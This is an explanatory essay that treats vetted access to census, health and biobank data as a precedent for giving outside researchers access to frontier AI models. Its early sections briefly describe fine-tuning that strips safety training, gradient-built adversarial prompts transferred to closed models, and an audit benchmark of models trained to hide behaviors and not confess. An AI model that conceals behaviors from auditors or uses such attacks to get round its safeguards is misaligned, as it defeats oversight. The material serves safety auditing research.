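# Vetted researcher access to sensitive data and shared facilities as a precedent for access to frontier AI models

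## What vetted access regimes do, and what a frontier model's internals are

A vetted access regime lets approved outsiders use a restricted resource for stated purposes and under set conditions. Statistical offices run such regimes for tax and census records, health bodies for patient and genomic data, and publicly funded laboratories for supercomputer time. Researchers now want something similar from the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable current general-purpose models. Most of these companies sell the use of their models but keep the inner workings private.

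In all of these fields, outsiders need to examine something that its holder cannot or will not publish. An economist who studies how firms respond to a tax needs individual returns, which the tax office has promised to keep confidential. A safety researcher who suspects that a model conceals something needs to look inside it, but the developer worries that a rival or a criminal will get a copy. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, describes two older options for data holders. They can anonymize the records before distributing them, on the assumption that users will not help protect the data, or they can have users sign a confidentiality agreement, on the assumption that they will. A holder who accepts neither assumption can require researchers to work with the data in a facility that the holder controls.

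### The Five Safes

At the beginning of 2003 the board of Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) received a proposal for a research data center where academics could analyze sensitive records under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a framework for thinking about the risks. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces the framework's spread to statistical offices in countries including Mexico, Norway and New Zealand. The original had four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs. A few years later the ONS added a fifth, data, so that the framework could also describe files open to everyone. According to Desai and colleagues, the name came about by accident in 2013, when somebody in New Zealand typed "felix ritchie Five Safes" into Google, and the framework's users preferred that to "VML Security Model".

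Each "safe" stands for a question. Suppose a university team wants hospital records to find out whether a common drug causes strokes.

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? Research on side effects probably is. Picking out patients to refuse for insurance is not.
- Safe people: can the holder trust these researchers to handle the data properly? It might insist on a training course before anyone logs in.
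- Safe settings: does the place of work prevent unauthorized use? A remote desktop that blocks downloads to a laptop goes a long way.
- Safe data: is the level of detail right? A year of birth may do where the hospital holds the full date.
- Safe outputs: could the results give somebody away? A table with a single stroke patient in a named village could.

"Safe" here is a matter of degree. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three versions of one dataset. An open version on the internet has no controls on users, so protection depends entirely on full anonymization. A version for download under license comes with an online application and some guidance, but still leaves out most geographical detail. In a secure facility, staff review each application, training is compulsory, the computers are isolated and somebody checks every output by hand, so little more than names and other direct identifiers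 has to be removed from the data. Stricter controls in one area allow looser ones in another, so it makes no sense to judge a regime by a single control.

The framework does not specify how strict the controls must be. Green and Ritchie mention a British government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless. They also confine their account to research on public-sector data. Desai and colleagues thought the framework general enough for any data owner, public or private, but a model is not a dataset, so applying the five questions to a model goes beyond their intended use.

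The word "enclave" causes confusion when people apply the "settings" question to AI, because it is used for two different things. A secure research environment, such as the NORC Data Enclave in the United States, is a controlled room or remote desktop where researchers work on restricted data that they cannot copy out. The researchers see the data, and protection depends on supervision, rules and locked-down computers. A hardware enclave is an isolated part of a processor that runs agreed code and can prove to outsiders which code it ran. Protection depends on the chip, and an outsider's code can run on material that the outsider never sees.

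### Inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might break into "com", "put" and "ation". For any stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Four kinds of numbers matter to anyone studying this process from the inside.

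Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of them, the matching code and enough computing power can run the model, so developers guard them closely. Researchers want the weights mainly so they can change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to fulfill it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A tester who can only send prompts to the finished product learns little about that risk. But researchers can fine-tune a model without having its weights. The developer can run the training on its own servers when a researcher requests it through an application programming interface (API), the channel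 by which outside software reaches the model.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. They can contain information that the model's answer leaves out. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives an example, which it describes as cherry-picked for clarity. A user asks the model, just between the two of them, what the user's gender is. The model replies that it has no information, but its activations carry strong signals for "female".

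Casper and colleagues describe a more practical use. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can collect answers that look even-handed, but no finite number of them rules out pandering elsewhere. With activations, the numbers inside the model, the auditor can train a classifier to tell whether the user sounded conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not track the difference and so cannot act on it. This is better evidence than many even-handed answers, but not proof, because the classifier may be a bad one.

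Gradients measure how a chosen quantity would change if each number in the model changed slightly. Developers use them in training to work out how to update the weights. A researcher can use them to attack the model by finding changes to a prompt that would make a forbidden answer more likely. Because text is made of discrete tokens, it can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the usual methods use gradients to narrow down which tokens to swap. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be unlikely to stumble on them. Outsiders can partly make up for the lack of gradients by building attacks on an open model and then trying them on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

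Logits are the scores that the model gives to each possible next token before the software chooses one. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the "temperature", which sets how random the choice is. If a model can answer a question only "yes" or "no", and the logit for "no" is 3.9 higher, then at a temperature of 1 it will answer "yes" about 2% of the time. A researcher with the logits can calculate this probability directly. A researcher without them could ask the question a hundred times and still have a 13% chance of never seeing a "yes", which is a serious handicap when studying rare but dangerous behavior.

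It is less clear how much all of this adds in a real investigation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used no internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many different openings, which the target had to continue as raw text. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some targets, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, but made little difference with others. One of these tools, meant to make the models more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

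The result counts against any claim that using a model's internals always works better than prompting, at least with present tools and an automated investigator that, as Sheshadri and colleagues found, often failed to use good evidence. But even the best-performing method required more access than a chatbot customer gets, because an ordinary chat window does not let a user give the model raw text to continue.

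### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for depth of access come from software testing. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as logits. White-box access covers all internals, including the weights, and allows fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add two more terms. With "de facto white-box" access, an outsider can run any procedure on the internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers background material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

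Definitions of these terms vary, even between papers that share an author. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Casper also co-wrote, class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. They reserve "white-box" for fine-tuning in which the evaluator also writes the formula that training optimizes. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore gives readers little information about what access the auditors had.

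Developers have reasons to hesitate at every step down this scale. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Keeping the weights on the company's servers does not fully solve this. Casper and colleagues think a small subset of the weights would be fairly harmless to share, but that certain combinations of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the rest. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities of output tokens can reveal a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

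*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) observes that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but that tight restrictions on access now could delay the safety research that later, more dangerous models will need.

### Three levels of access

An outside evaluator needs information about a model and time to work, as well as deep access to it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish these three needs, then combine them into three levels, each of which includes what the level before it offers.

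| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including versions without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and safety filters switched off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, probabilities of output tokens, control over how the software picks tokens | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom objective; direct access to safety filters |
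| Information | Topics covered in training, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Tool and sampling settings, detailed account of how the developer tested the model | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
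| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes, or releases that hinge on the result |

Even Level 1 goes well beyond what a paying customer gets, and in practice evaluators often have far less than 20 days. More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the whole training dataset who can only send prompts will still struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior), and one with only a week will not get through a thick file of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could provide Level 2 today and call Level 3 experimental.

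The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, concerns only what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign promise internal and external evaluators "adequate access to the model", including activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It does not specify which evaluators should see which models' gradients. Charnock and colleagues, who wrote with the Code in mind, match their three levels of access to those three standards, but this is their own reading.

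The vagueness has mattered more since August 2, 2026. From that date, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, the Commission can obtain access to models for evaluation and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers do not by themselves give independent researchers access.

### Four questions

The Five Safes help a data holder decide what to permit, but are less useful to the person applying for access. Desai and colleagues note that stricter checks at project approval lower the direct risk to the data owner, but that public bodies rarely count what society loses when a valid project does not go ahead. A comparison between fields has to include refusals as well as leaks, and four questions cover most of what it needs to examine.

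1. Who gets in, and who decides? The holder may choose its own visitors, or a committee or public authority may do it.
2. Where does the work happen? It may be on the researcher's own computer, in a secure research environment, or on the holder's machines through an interface.
3. What may leave? The answer has to deal with tables and papers, and also with trained models and with findings that embarrass the holder.
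4. What happens when somebody breaks a rule, or when the holder refuses a request? A regime may have penalties for the researcher and no appeal against the holder.

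## Research data centers for official statistics

The US Census Bureau has detailed written answers to all four questions. It works with universities and other partners to run the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a network of secure environments where researchers can use the individual records behind official statistics. The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page reported 37 centers in February 2026, and its *Partner and Collaborating Agencies* page lists seven federal agencies that supply data directly through them. A Census Bureau notice last revised in April 2025 mentions more than 600 projects, finished and unfinished, that use the Bureau's own data.

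An economist may want to know whether a state tax credit led manufacturers to hire more people. Published tables give employment by industry and county, but she needs each firm's confidential payroll figures from before and after the credit.

### Applying

Until late 2022, a researcher had to work out which agency held the records and then follow that agency's own procedure. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) required a common procedure. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) manages it and describes it in the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (NCSES, 2026). All 16 recognized federal statistical agencies and units must now use the same application form and review criteria. A shared catalog lists 1,564 confidential datasets. An agency has 84 days to review a request for its own data, and the limit is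 168 days for requests that involve several agencies. No limit applies when a party outside the system, such as a state government, must also agree. The Act also calls for an appeals process for rejected applicants.

Under the Act, each agency still judges requests for its own data, and the laws governing those data still differ.

The main obstacle to using census records is a legal test that has little to do with the merit of the research. Title 13 of the US Code, the law that governs the census, lets only sworn staff see individual records and has no category for visiting academics. Academics can get access through a clause that allows the Bureau to use "temporary staff" to assist with its own work. *The Researcher Handbook* (Census Bureau, 2026) explains that a project therefore has to benefit the Bureau's data programs. An economist with a good question about tax credits would still have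 to meet this requirement. She might propose to test a method for spotting firms that the Bureau has filed under the wrong industry, and show how this would improve its business surveys.

The researcher must report to the Bureau every year on progress toward the benefits she promised, and write at least one working paper and one technical report. At the end she must certify what she delivered, and the Bureau will not release her final results until she does. The Bureau also tells applicants that appointments are at its discretion and that nobody has a right to one.

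### Sworn status

After her project is approved, she must still obtain Special Sworn Status before she can enter the data center, which involves a federal background check and an oath. From then on she faces the same penalties as Bureau employees for disclosing confidential information: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. She must keep the records confidential for the rest of her life.

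The status covers one approved project. She may use only the datasets in her proposal, and only for the research it describes. Casual browsing of the records is illegal. To pursue a new idea partway through, she must either request an expansion of scope, which the Census Bureau grants rarely and at most twice per project, or submit a new proposal. These rules suit a study with a settled question but would hamper a researcher who wants to explore the data before deciding what to study.

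### At the terminal

The economist works on the Bureau's central servers through a "thin client", a computer without a hard drive. No census or tax files are stored at any of the centers, and the network has no connection to the internet. She may not bring in a laptop or a memory stick, but she may keep her phone and listen to music she downloaded beforehand.

If she has her own file on which firms claimed the credit, Bureau staff must load it for her, after checking that the project needs it. She may not carry handwritten notes out of the room, email a result from memory, or discuss uncleared findings with a co-author outside it, even if the co-author has also taken the oath. Some researchers can apply to work remotely if they and their projects meet the Bureau's criteria.

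### Getting a result out

When the economist has a table she wants to publish, she writes a memo describing every sample behind it and attaches supporting counts. Under the Census Bureau's (2024) review procedures, the center's administrator checks the request first and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, who either approves it or takes it to the Disclosure Review Board. Notes and computer programs go through the same process.

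*Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (Census Bureau, 2023) lists the rules that the reviewers apply. Some of the main ones are:

- Every figure must rest on at least three people, households or firms. For tax data the minimum rises to 10 for a state, 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a ZIP code.
- Researchers round most estimates to four significant digits and round the number of observations more coarsely, so that 1,234 firms become 1,200. Any number below 15 appears only as "less than 15".
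- A true median is usually some real firm's figure. Researchers replace it with the average of at least 11 observations around the middle.
- Scatterplots of individual firms generally stay inside. So do some comments in computer code: the Bureau gives "Only a few observations were dropped here" as an example of a problem.

Business data need a further check, because one large firm can account for most of an industry. Suppose eleven firms have total sales of $480 million. The largest sells $400 million, the second $50 million and the other nine $30 million combined. The total passes the count rule, because eleven firms is above the minimum of three.

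The trouble is the second firm. It knows its own sales, so it can subtract 50 from the published 480 and conclude that its big rival sells at most 430. The true figure is 400. The estimate is off by exactly what the nine small firms sell, which is 30, or 7.5% of the rival's sales. The Bureau's test for data from 1992 onward asks whether that margin is wide enough:

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p / 100) × x₁

X is the total, x₁ the largest firm's figure and x₂ the second largest. With p set at 10, the left side is 480 − 400 − 50 = 30 and the right side is 40. The total fails, and the Bureau withholds it. Had the nine small firms sold 40 between them, it would have passed. (For data from before 1992 the Bureau limits the combined share of the two largest firms instead, which here is about 94%.)

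The 10% is only an illustration. The real value of p is secret, and researchers who learn it may not share it. A competitor who knew it could make the estimate more precise, because any published total would then show that the smaller firms' sales are at least p% of the leader's.

### Differencing

A table can also reveal a firm's data when combined with another table. Suppose the total of 480 had been published anyway. A year later the economist drops one firm from her sample, perhaps because it moved its headquarters abroad, and publishes a new total of 430. Anyone can subtract 430 from 480 and learn that the missing firm sold 50. Rounding to four significant digits does not help, because neither total has that many. Both totals in this small industry would fail the 10% test on their own, but subtraction can also reveal a firm's sales when both totals pass.

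The Census Bureau calls the leftover group an "implicit sample" and applies the usual rules to it. If a researcher has released average employment for all establishments and wants the same figure for those with at least 100 workers, she must also show that the group with fewer than 100 workers is large and varied enough. She has to check for such overlaps within her request, with her earlier releases, and with anything published from the same data by other projects or the Bureau. The Bureau admits that knowing every earlier release from a sample can be "difficult if not impossible", so it only asks researchers to keep track of their own.

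Two limits on the number of estimates partly close this gap. With enough statistics from the same records, an attacker can treat each one as an equation and try to solve for the records. An officer can therefore approve at most 5,000 estimates from the same or closely related samples before the board must review them. The board must also review requests with fewer than 30 people, households or firms per estimate. If the economist's sample has 3,000 firms, an officer can approve up to 100 estimates, counting a coefficient and its standard error as one. Splitting a large request into small ones does not avoid these limits, because the Bureau adds them up.

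The limits make mistakes hard to correct. If the economist finds a coding error after her first release, the corrected estimate also counts toward her allowance. If the correction changes her sample by only a handful of firms, the difference between the old and new samples may be too small to pass review, and the Bureau may refuse to release the corrected estimate. It advises researchers not to publish from a sample that might still change. For a conference talk, she can ask to release only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant. Such a request gets a faster review and normally doesn't count toward her allowance.

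In these rules, "approve" refers only to disclosure risk, not to her conclusions. If she finds that the tax credit did nothing, or that the Bureau's industry codes are full of errors, she can publish that with a disclaimer that the views are her own. The Bureau can still hold back results that fall outside the approved project, so she may not be able to publish something she found by chance while studying something else.

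The Bureau often requires researchers to add random noise to estimates for places with fewer people than the least populous state. But in June 2026 the Department of Commerce issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, an order that binds the Bureau and bars added noise in "any statistical product". The Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026) reports that several scientific societies expect less privacy, less usable data, or both. According to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), Bureau leaders said at a conference in August that the order does not cover research-center work that carries the standard disclaimer, though they were still reviewing projects done jointly with Bureau staff. The economist's own paper is therefore probably exempt, but a paper with a Bureau co-author may not be. Hart also expects the order to reduce detail in public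 statistics for small areas and small groups, which could send more researchers to the centers.

### Breaking the rules

The Census Bureau distinguishes between researchers who skip review and researchers who reveal confidential information. If the economist emails a colleague an uncleared table that would have passed review, she temporarily loses access and her department chair normally gets a copy of the warning letter. A second offense brings a one-year ban on new projects, and a third brings a lifetime ban. If the table reveals confidential information, the Bureau suspends her sworn status immediately and may ban her for life or refer the case to the Department of Justice.

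Her colleagues also have a stake in her behavior, because the Bureau may close a center, temporarily or permanently, after two or more breaches there within twelve months.

It is much harder to establish how often any of this happens, and the handbook has no count of breaches. Investigators keep a suspected researcher's name confidential until they have confirmed a breach, and letters then go to the researcher's institution and the officials concerned. The public might never hear of a breach, even a confirmed one, so a lack of known scandals is only weak evidence that the controls work.

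### Who stays outside

The Census Bureau requires everyone who works in the centers to have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years, which excludes most researchers based abroad. The rule applies regardless of citizenship, so a foreign doctoral student in her fourth year at an American university can meet it, but an American who has just returned from three years in London cannot. A change of visa can also make a researcher ineligible.

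The centers set their own fees, so the cost depends on where a researcher works. The Bureau warns researchers that they may not keep their access at the same price if they change employers. Researchers who use a second center for a project may have to pay there as well. The Bureau lets researchers return at no extra charge to do a reasonable amount of work requested by a journal's referees.

Delay affects everyone. The review averages below come from NCSES, and the times for releasing results from the Census Bureau.

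| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Review of an application to one agency | 53 days on average in 2025 (limit 84) |
| Review of an application to several agencies | 129 days on average in 2025 (limit 168) |
| Review that needs consent from outside the system | 196 days on average since December 2022 (no limit) |
| Background check and sworn status | No time limit in the handbook |
| Release of results | At least 6 weeks, longer if the board is involved |
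| Release of computer programs | At least 1 week, several for large amounts |

If only one agency is involved and nothing goes wrong, the economist spends about three months waiting for the first and last reviews. The background check adds to this, and every further batch of results means another wait. A tenured professor can plan around these delays, but a doctoral student with two years of funding left has to think hard about whether to start.

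These averages leave out people who could not apply, and there were many in 2025. Four agencies paused reviews, postponed application windows or withdrew data that year. According to NCSES, the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended all but six of its restricted datasets for lack of resources and canceled nearly all projects that used the others, including some already under way. The six that remained account for about 80% of its applications. A freeze on personnel work kept the tax authority's statistics division from bringing in researchers whose projects it had approved in 2024. Across all agencies, researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025, about a quarter fewer than the average for the previous two years.

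The Evidence Act's deadlines did not prevent this. When an agency fails to comply, the White House budget office is supposed to work with it until it does, and in 2025 that meant public notices, emails to applicants and regular updates. The Act's appeals process is for refusals, so researchers whose applications nobody is reading cannot use it.

Some of the pauses were still in effect in June 2026. The application portal moved to a new government site that month, and *One Front Door, Years in the Making* (Garnier, 2026) presents the move as the arrival of unified access to federal data. The *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (NSF, 2026), issued the same month, opens with notices that the education statistics agency is taking no new applications and that the tax statistics division has postponed its research program, with no date for a decision.

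Staff losses explain a good deal of this. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, found that all 13 principal statistical agencies had lost staff since January 2025. The Census Bureau's headcount fell by 19.3% between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years. The education statistics agency went from about 100 people to 12, even after some rehiring. These totals cover whole agencies, so they do not show how many people are left to read proposals or check tables, but both jobs need experienced staff.

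Pierson and colleagues report that most statistical agencies received about as much funding for 2026 as for 2025, which is a cut after inflation. The administration has asked for substantial reductions at most of them in 2027, with preparations for the 2030 census as the main exception. At the start of July, The Census Project expected Congress to miss the September deadline for the new budget and use temporary funding instead.

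### Accreditation in Britain

In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 allows public authorities to share records for research once they have removed identifying details, provided the research is in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, accredits the researcher, the project and the secure environment separately.

To become an accredited researcher, the economist would need a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or about three years' experience of quantitative research. She would also take a training course and agree to be named on a public register. Accreditation lasts five years and carries over between projects, although each new project needs its own approval, whereas American sworn status covers only one project. The maximum prison term for unlawful disclosure is two years, compared with five in the United States.

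The larger difference is what she has to promise. In Britain she would argue that the public benefits from knowing whether the tax credit worked. She would not have to find a problem with the statistical office's industry codes and offer to fix it. The American test gives the Bureau a reason to want her there, which may help when staff are scarce, but it favors projects that are useful to the data holder. A study that only answers the researcher's own question has a weaker claim to access, however much the public would like to know the answer.

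The British act left a large gap when Parliament passed it, because its research power excluded bodies that provide health services and adult social care. Researchers who want patients' records therefore have to go through separate arrangements.

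## British health data and the export of trained models

One of these arrangements, OpenSAFELY, lets researchers analyze the patient records of general practitioners (GPs) in England without having to look at individual records. Researchers and software developers at the University of Oxford built it with public money. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, shares legal responsibility for the data with the GP practices.

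### Sending the code to the records

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a common drug causes strokes. The documentation from OpenSAFELY and an account by the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the system, describe roughly this procedure:

1. She defines the data she needs in ehrQL, a query language written for health records. She might ask for every adult who took the drug, with their age and the date of any later stroke.
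2. The software generates dummy patients in the same format. She writes her analysis in R, Python or Stata and tests it on them.
3. She posts the code on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with some background on the project, and asks the system to run it.
4. The system runs the code on the real records inside a secure environment. A public web page shows who requested the run, what it did and when.
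5. She looks at the resulting tables and graphs in a tool called Airlock, which is also inside the secure environment.
6. Reviewers check the results for anything that could identify a patient. Only summary tables and graphs come out.

The stroke researcher never sees real patient records, so she can't memorize any, as an economist working directly with confidential records at a Census Bureau terminal could. The log is also unusually open, so anyone who reads it can notice if her code looks up something unrelated to strokes. Reviewers still have to check her output, because code written with no bad intent can produce a table with one patient in it. The arrangement is also less convenient for her, because dummy patients lack the oddities of real ones and she may learn about a problem in the data only when a run fails or a table looks wrong.

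The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the system was supporting 181 projects from 30 organizations and had delivered over a hundred completed outputs. Its best-known study, from 2020, used the records of more than 17 million adults to identify conditions and characteristics associated with death from COVID-19. Later work covered vaccination, antibiotics and a randomized trial. Government directions at first limited the system to topics related to COVID-19. New directions in 2025 opened it to any healthcare topic on a pilot basis, so the stroke study would now qualify.

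### UK Biobank's downloads

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health data and biological samples from 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. From 2012, approved researchers anywhere in the world could download records with names and addresses removed. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the records secure, not share them, and delete them at the end of the project, normally after three years.

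UK Biobank regarded this as an application of the Five Safes. According to its oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026), "safe settings" meant a contract with strict security requirements, and "safe outputs" meant that staff reviewed researchers' publications. UK Biobank had no control over the computers researchers used. Green and Ritchie's objection to organizations that declare themselves "Five Safes compliant" seems fair here.

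UK Biobank began moving to a platform mainly because its files were getting too big for most research groups to afford to store. It had decided to sequence every volunteer's whole genome, which would produce petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and it estimates that storing that much costs millions of pounds a year. So it built a cloud platform, opened it to all researchers in September 2021 and kept the genomes there. This gave it more control over who used the data, but it let researchers keep downloading nearly all its other data until mid-2024, when it judged that the platform could support most kinds of research. By then it had provided downloads to more than 4,000 projects.

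From August 2024 the platform blocked downloads of the original data files, but researchers still needed to export their results, and nobody checked whether a "results" file was really an altered copy of the data. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that UK Biobank claimed to run a secure research environment "seemingly without output checking".

Some researchers had also exposed data by accident when they posted volunteers' records on GitHub along with the code that journals encourage them to publish. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a Guardian investigation, also from March 2026, that found dozens of such cases. One file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. UK Biobank has suspended a major American university because one of its researchers was careless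 with the data.

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings to investigate, all of which UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer volunteers' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers.

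For two of the three listings, the lead researchers at the hospitals said that someone not registered on the project (a postgraduate researcher at one hospital, a temporary employee at the other) had used a registered colleague's account to export data. The source of the third listing is still unclear. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, though the committee warns that it had to rely heavily on what the hospitals told it.

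Vetting could not have stopped these two people, because they never applied. An output check might have stopped them, and the committee expects that such an incident should no longer be possible once a check is in place. That is a little optimistic, since a person with a borrowed password could still photograph a screen, though removing half a million records that way would be much harder.

The harm to volunteers is hard to judge. UK Biobank knows of no outsider who has re-identified a volunteer without that volunteer's cooperation. Of about 425,000 contactable volunteers, 158 had confirmed by May 22 that they were withdrawing at least partly from the study.

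The harm to researchers was more immediate. On April 23 UK Biobank closed the platform, stopped analyses that were still running and emailed 28,582 researchers to say that it expected to reopen in early May. Some later wrote to UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines and funded projects that were running out of time. Nearly five thousand people use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their results by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. It is buying an automated system instead, which it hopes to have in 2027.

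In *UKB-RAP* (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, announced a phased reopening of the platform from September, at first with no downloads and later with a manual check of limited capacity. The reopening did not begin in September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on November 13 that an outside security firm had cleared the platform, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies controlling national health data. The latest sign of progress is a modest one, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), which invites researchers to a briefing on December 16 about the "staged reopening".

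### How a model can reveal its training data

Even a working output check is designed mostly for tables, graphs and files of results, but a growing number of health researchers want to export trained models. For example, they might train a model on patients' records to predict who will have a stroke, then want to test it on another hospital's patients or use it in a clinic. The same issue would arise with frontier models, because an auditor who trains a classifier on a model's activations also produces a trained model that somebody has to clear for release.

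Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the records. If the model is flexible and the records are few, it may fit them partly by storing details about individuals instead of learning a general pattern. Some kinds of model contain the records themselves. A nearest-neighbor model stores patient records and predicts by looking up the most similar ones, so anyone who receives the model also receives the records. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, and a branch that ends in a single patient is as revealing as a table cell with a count of one.

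Nobody can read patient records directly from a neural network's weights in this way, but an attacker can still learn about patients by querying the model. In a membership inference attack, for example, an insurer might have a woman's age, weight and blood results and want to know whether she took part in a study of people with HIV. It enters her details into a model trained on that study. If the model's prediction for her is much more confident than its predictions for similar people who were not in the study, she was probably in it, and everyone in the study has HIV. In a related attack, the insurer knows every field in her record except one, tries each possible value and sees which one the model fits best. An attacker may also be able to prompt a generative model, which produces new text or data, until it reproduces a training record.

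A common way to score a membership attack is its advantage:

advantage = P(flagged | in the training data) − P(flagged | not in the training data)

An attack that flags 55% of the people in the training data and 50% of everyone else has an advantage of 0.05, which is barely better than guessing. But that figure is an average, and the same attack might pick out one patient with a rare disease almost every time.

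A reviewer can check a table by counting the people behind each figure, but there is no comparable count for a model with a million weights. A dishonest researcher could also hide records in the weights.

### Attacking a model before releasing it

GRAIMATTER, a publicly funded British project that ran for eight months in 2022, studied the risks of exporting trained models and developed methods and tools to help reviewers check them. Its *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) drew on discussions with members of the public. The full recommendations cover steps to take before a project begins and while it is running. A reviewer who first hears about a model when it is finished may be too late to test it properly. To run a membership attack, for instance, the reviewer needs some comparable records that the researcher kept out of the training data.

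A follow-up project, SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), developed the tools further. While a researcher is building a model, the software warns about settings that make it more likely to memorize people, such as those that allow a branch of a decision tree to end in a single patient. Once the model is finished, reviewers can test it with simulated attacks, including membership inference. A person still decides whether the model can be exported. Failed attacks are useful evidence, but they do not rule out a better attack later.

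Using the tools also requires expertise. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, which analyzes the operational risks for managers of such facilities, describes checking models as very much a specialist activity in which areas of uncertainty remain. The University of Dundee's *GRAIMATTER* page lists a newer framework, RELEASE-AI, which several people from the original project presented in the fall of 2025.

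At least one secure environment assesses models for release. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* asks researchers to document each step, including how they selected and transformed the data, so that staff can judge how likely the model is to reveal someone's identity.

### Holders that keep models in

Other data holders have decided not to risk releasing trained models. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) gives researchers access to data from long-running population studies, linked to other records. In its December 2025 policy, UK LLC allowed researchers to bring models into its secure environment if it approved their applications, but not to take any model out "under any circumstances". The ban applied to every type of model and every intended use, because a model's weights might contain sensitive details about participants.

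UK LLC acknowledged that researchers might want to test a model on outside data or use it in a clinic, but this policy prevented both, even if the model was harmless. UK LLC did encourage them to share their code with other researchers inside the environment. It was also concerned that a general-purpose model can predict far more medical outcomes than a project has permission to study, so staff audit projects and outputs to check that researchers stay within their approved question.

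UK LLC has since tightened its policy, and the version of May 21, 2026 also bars researchers from bringing in pre-trained models or weights. They can still use AI methods inside, which presumably means training a model there from scratch. UK LLC mentions public concerns about security, disclosure and biased results, and expects to relax the import ban as people understand the risks better.

Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* is close to UK LLC's earlier position. Researchers may import a model after a review and train models inside the research environment. They may take out test statistics and suitable predictions, but not the trained models. Genomics England will not approve a project whose aim is to train a model and export it. It is reviewing its rules too.

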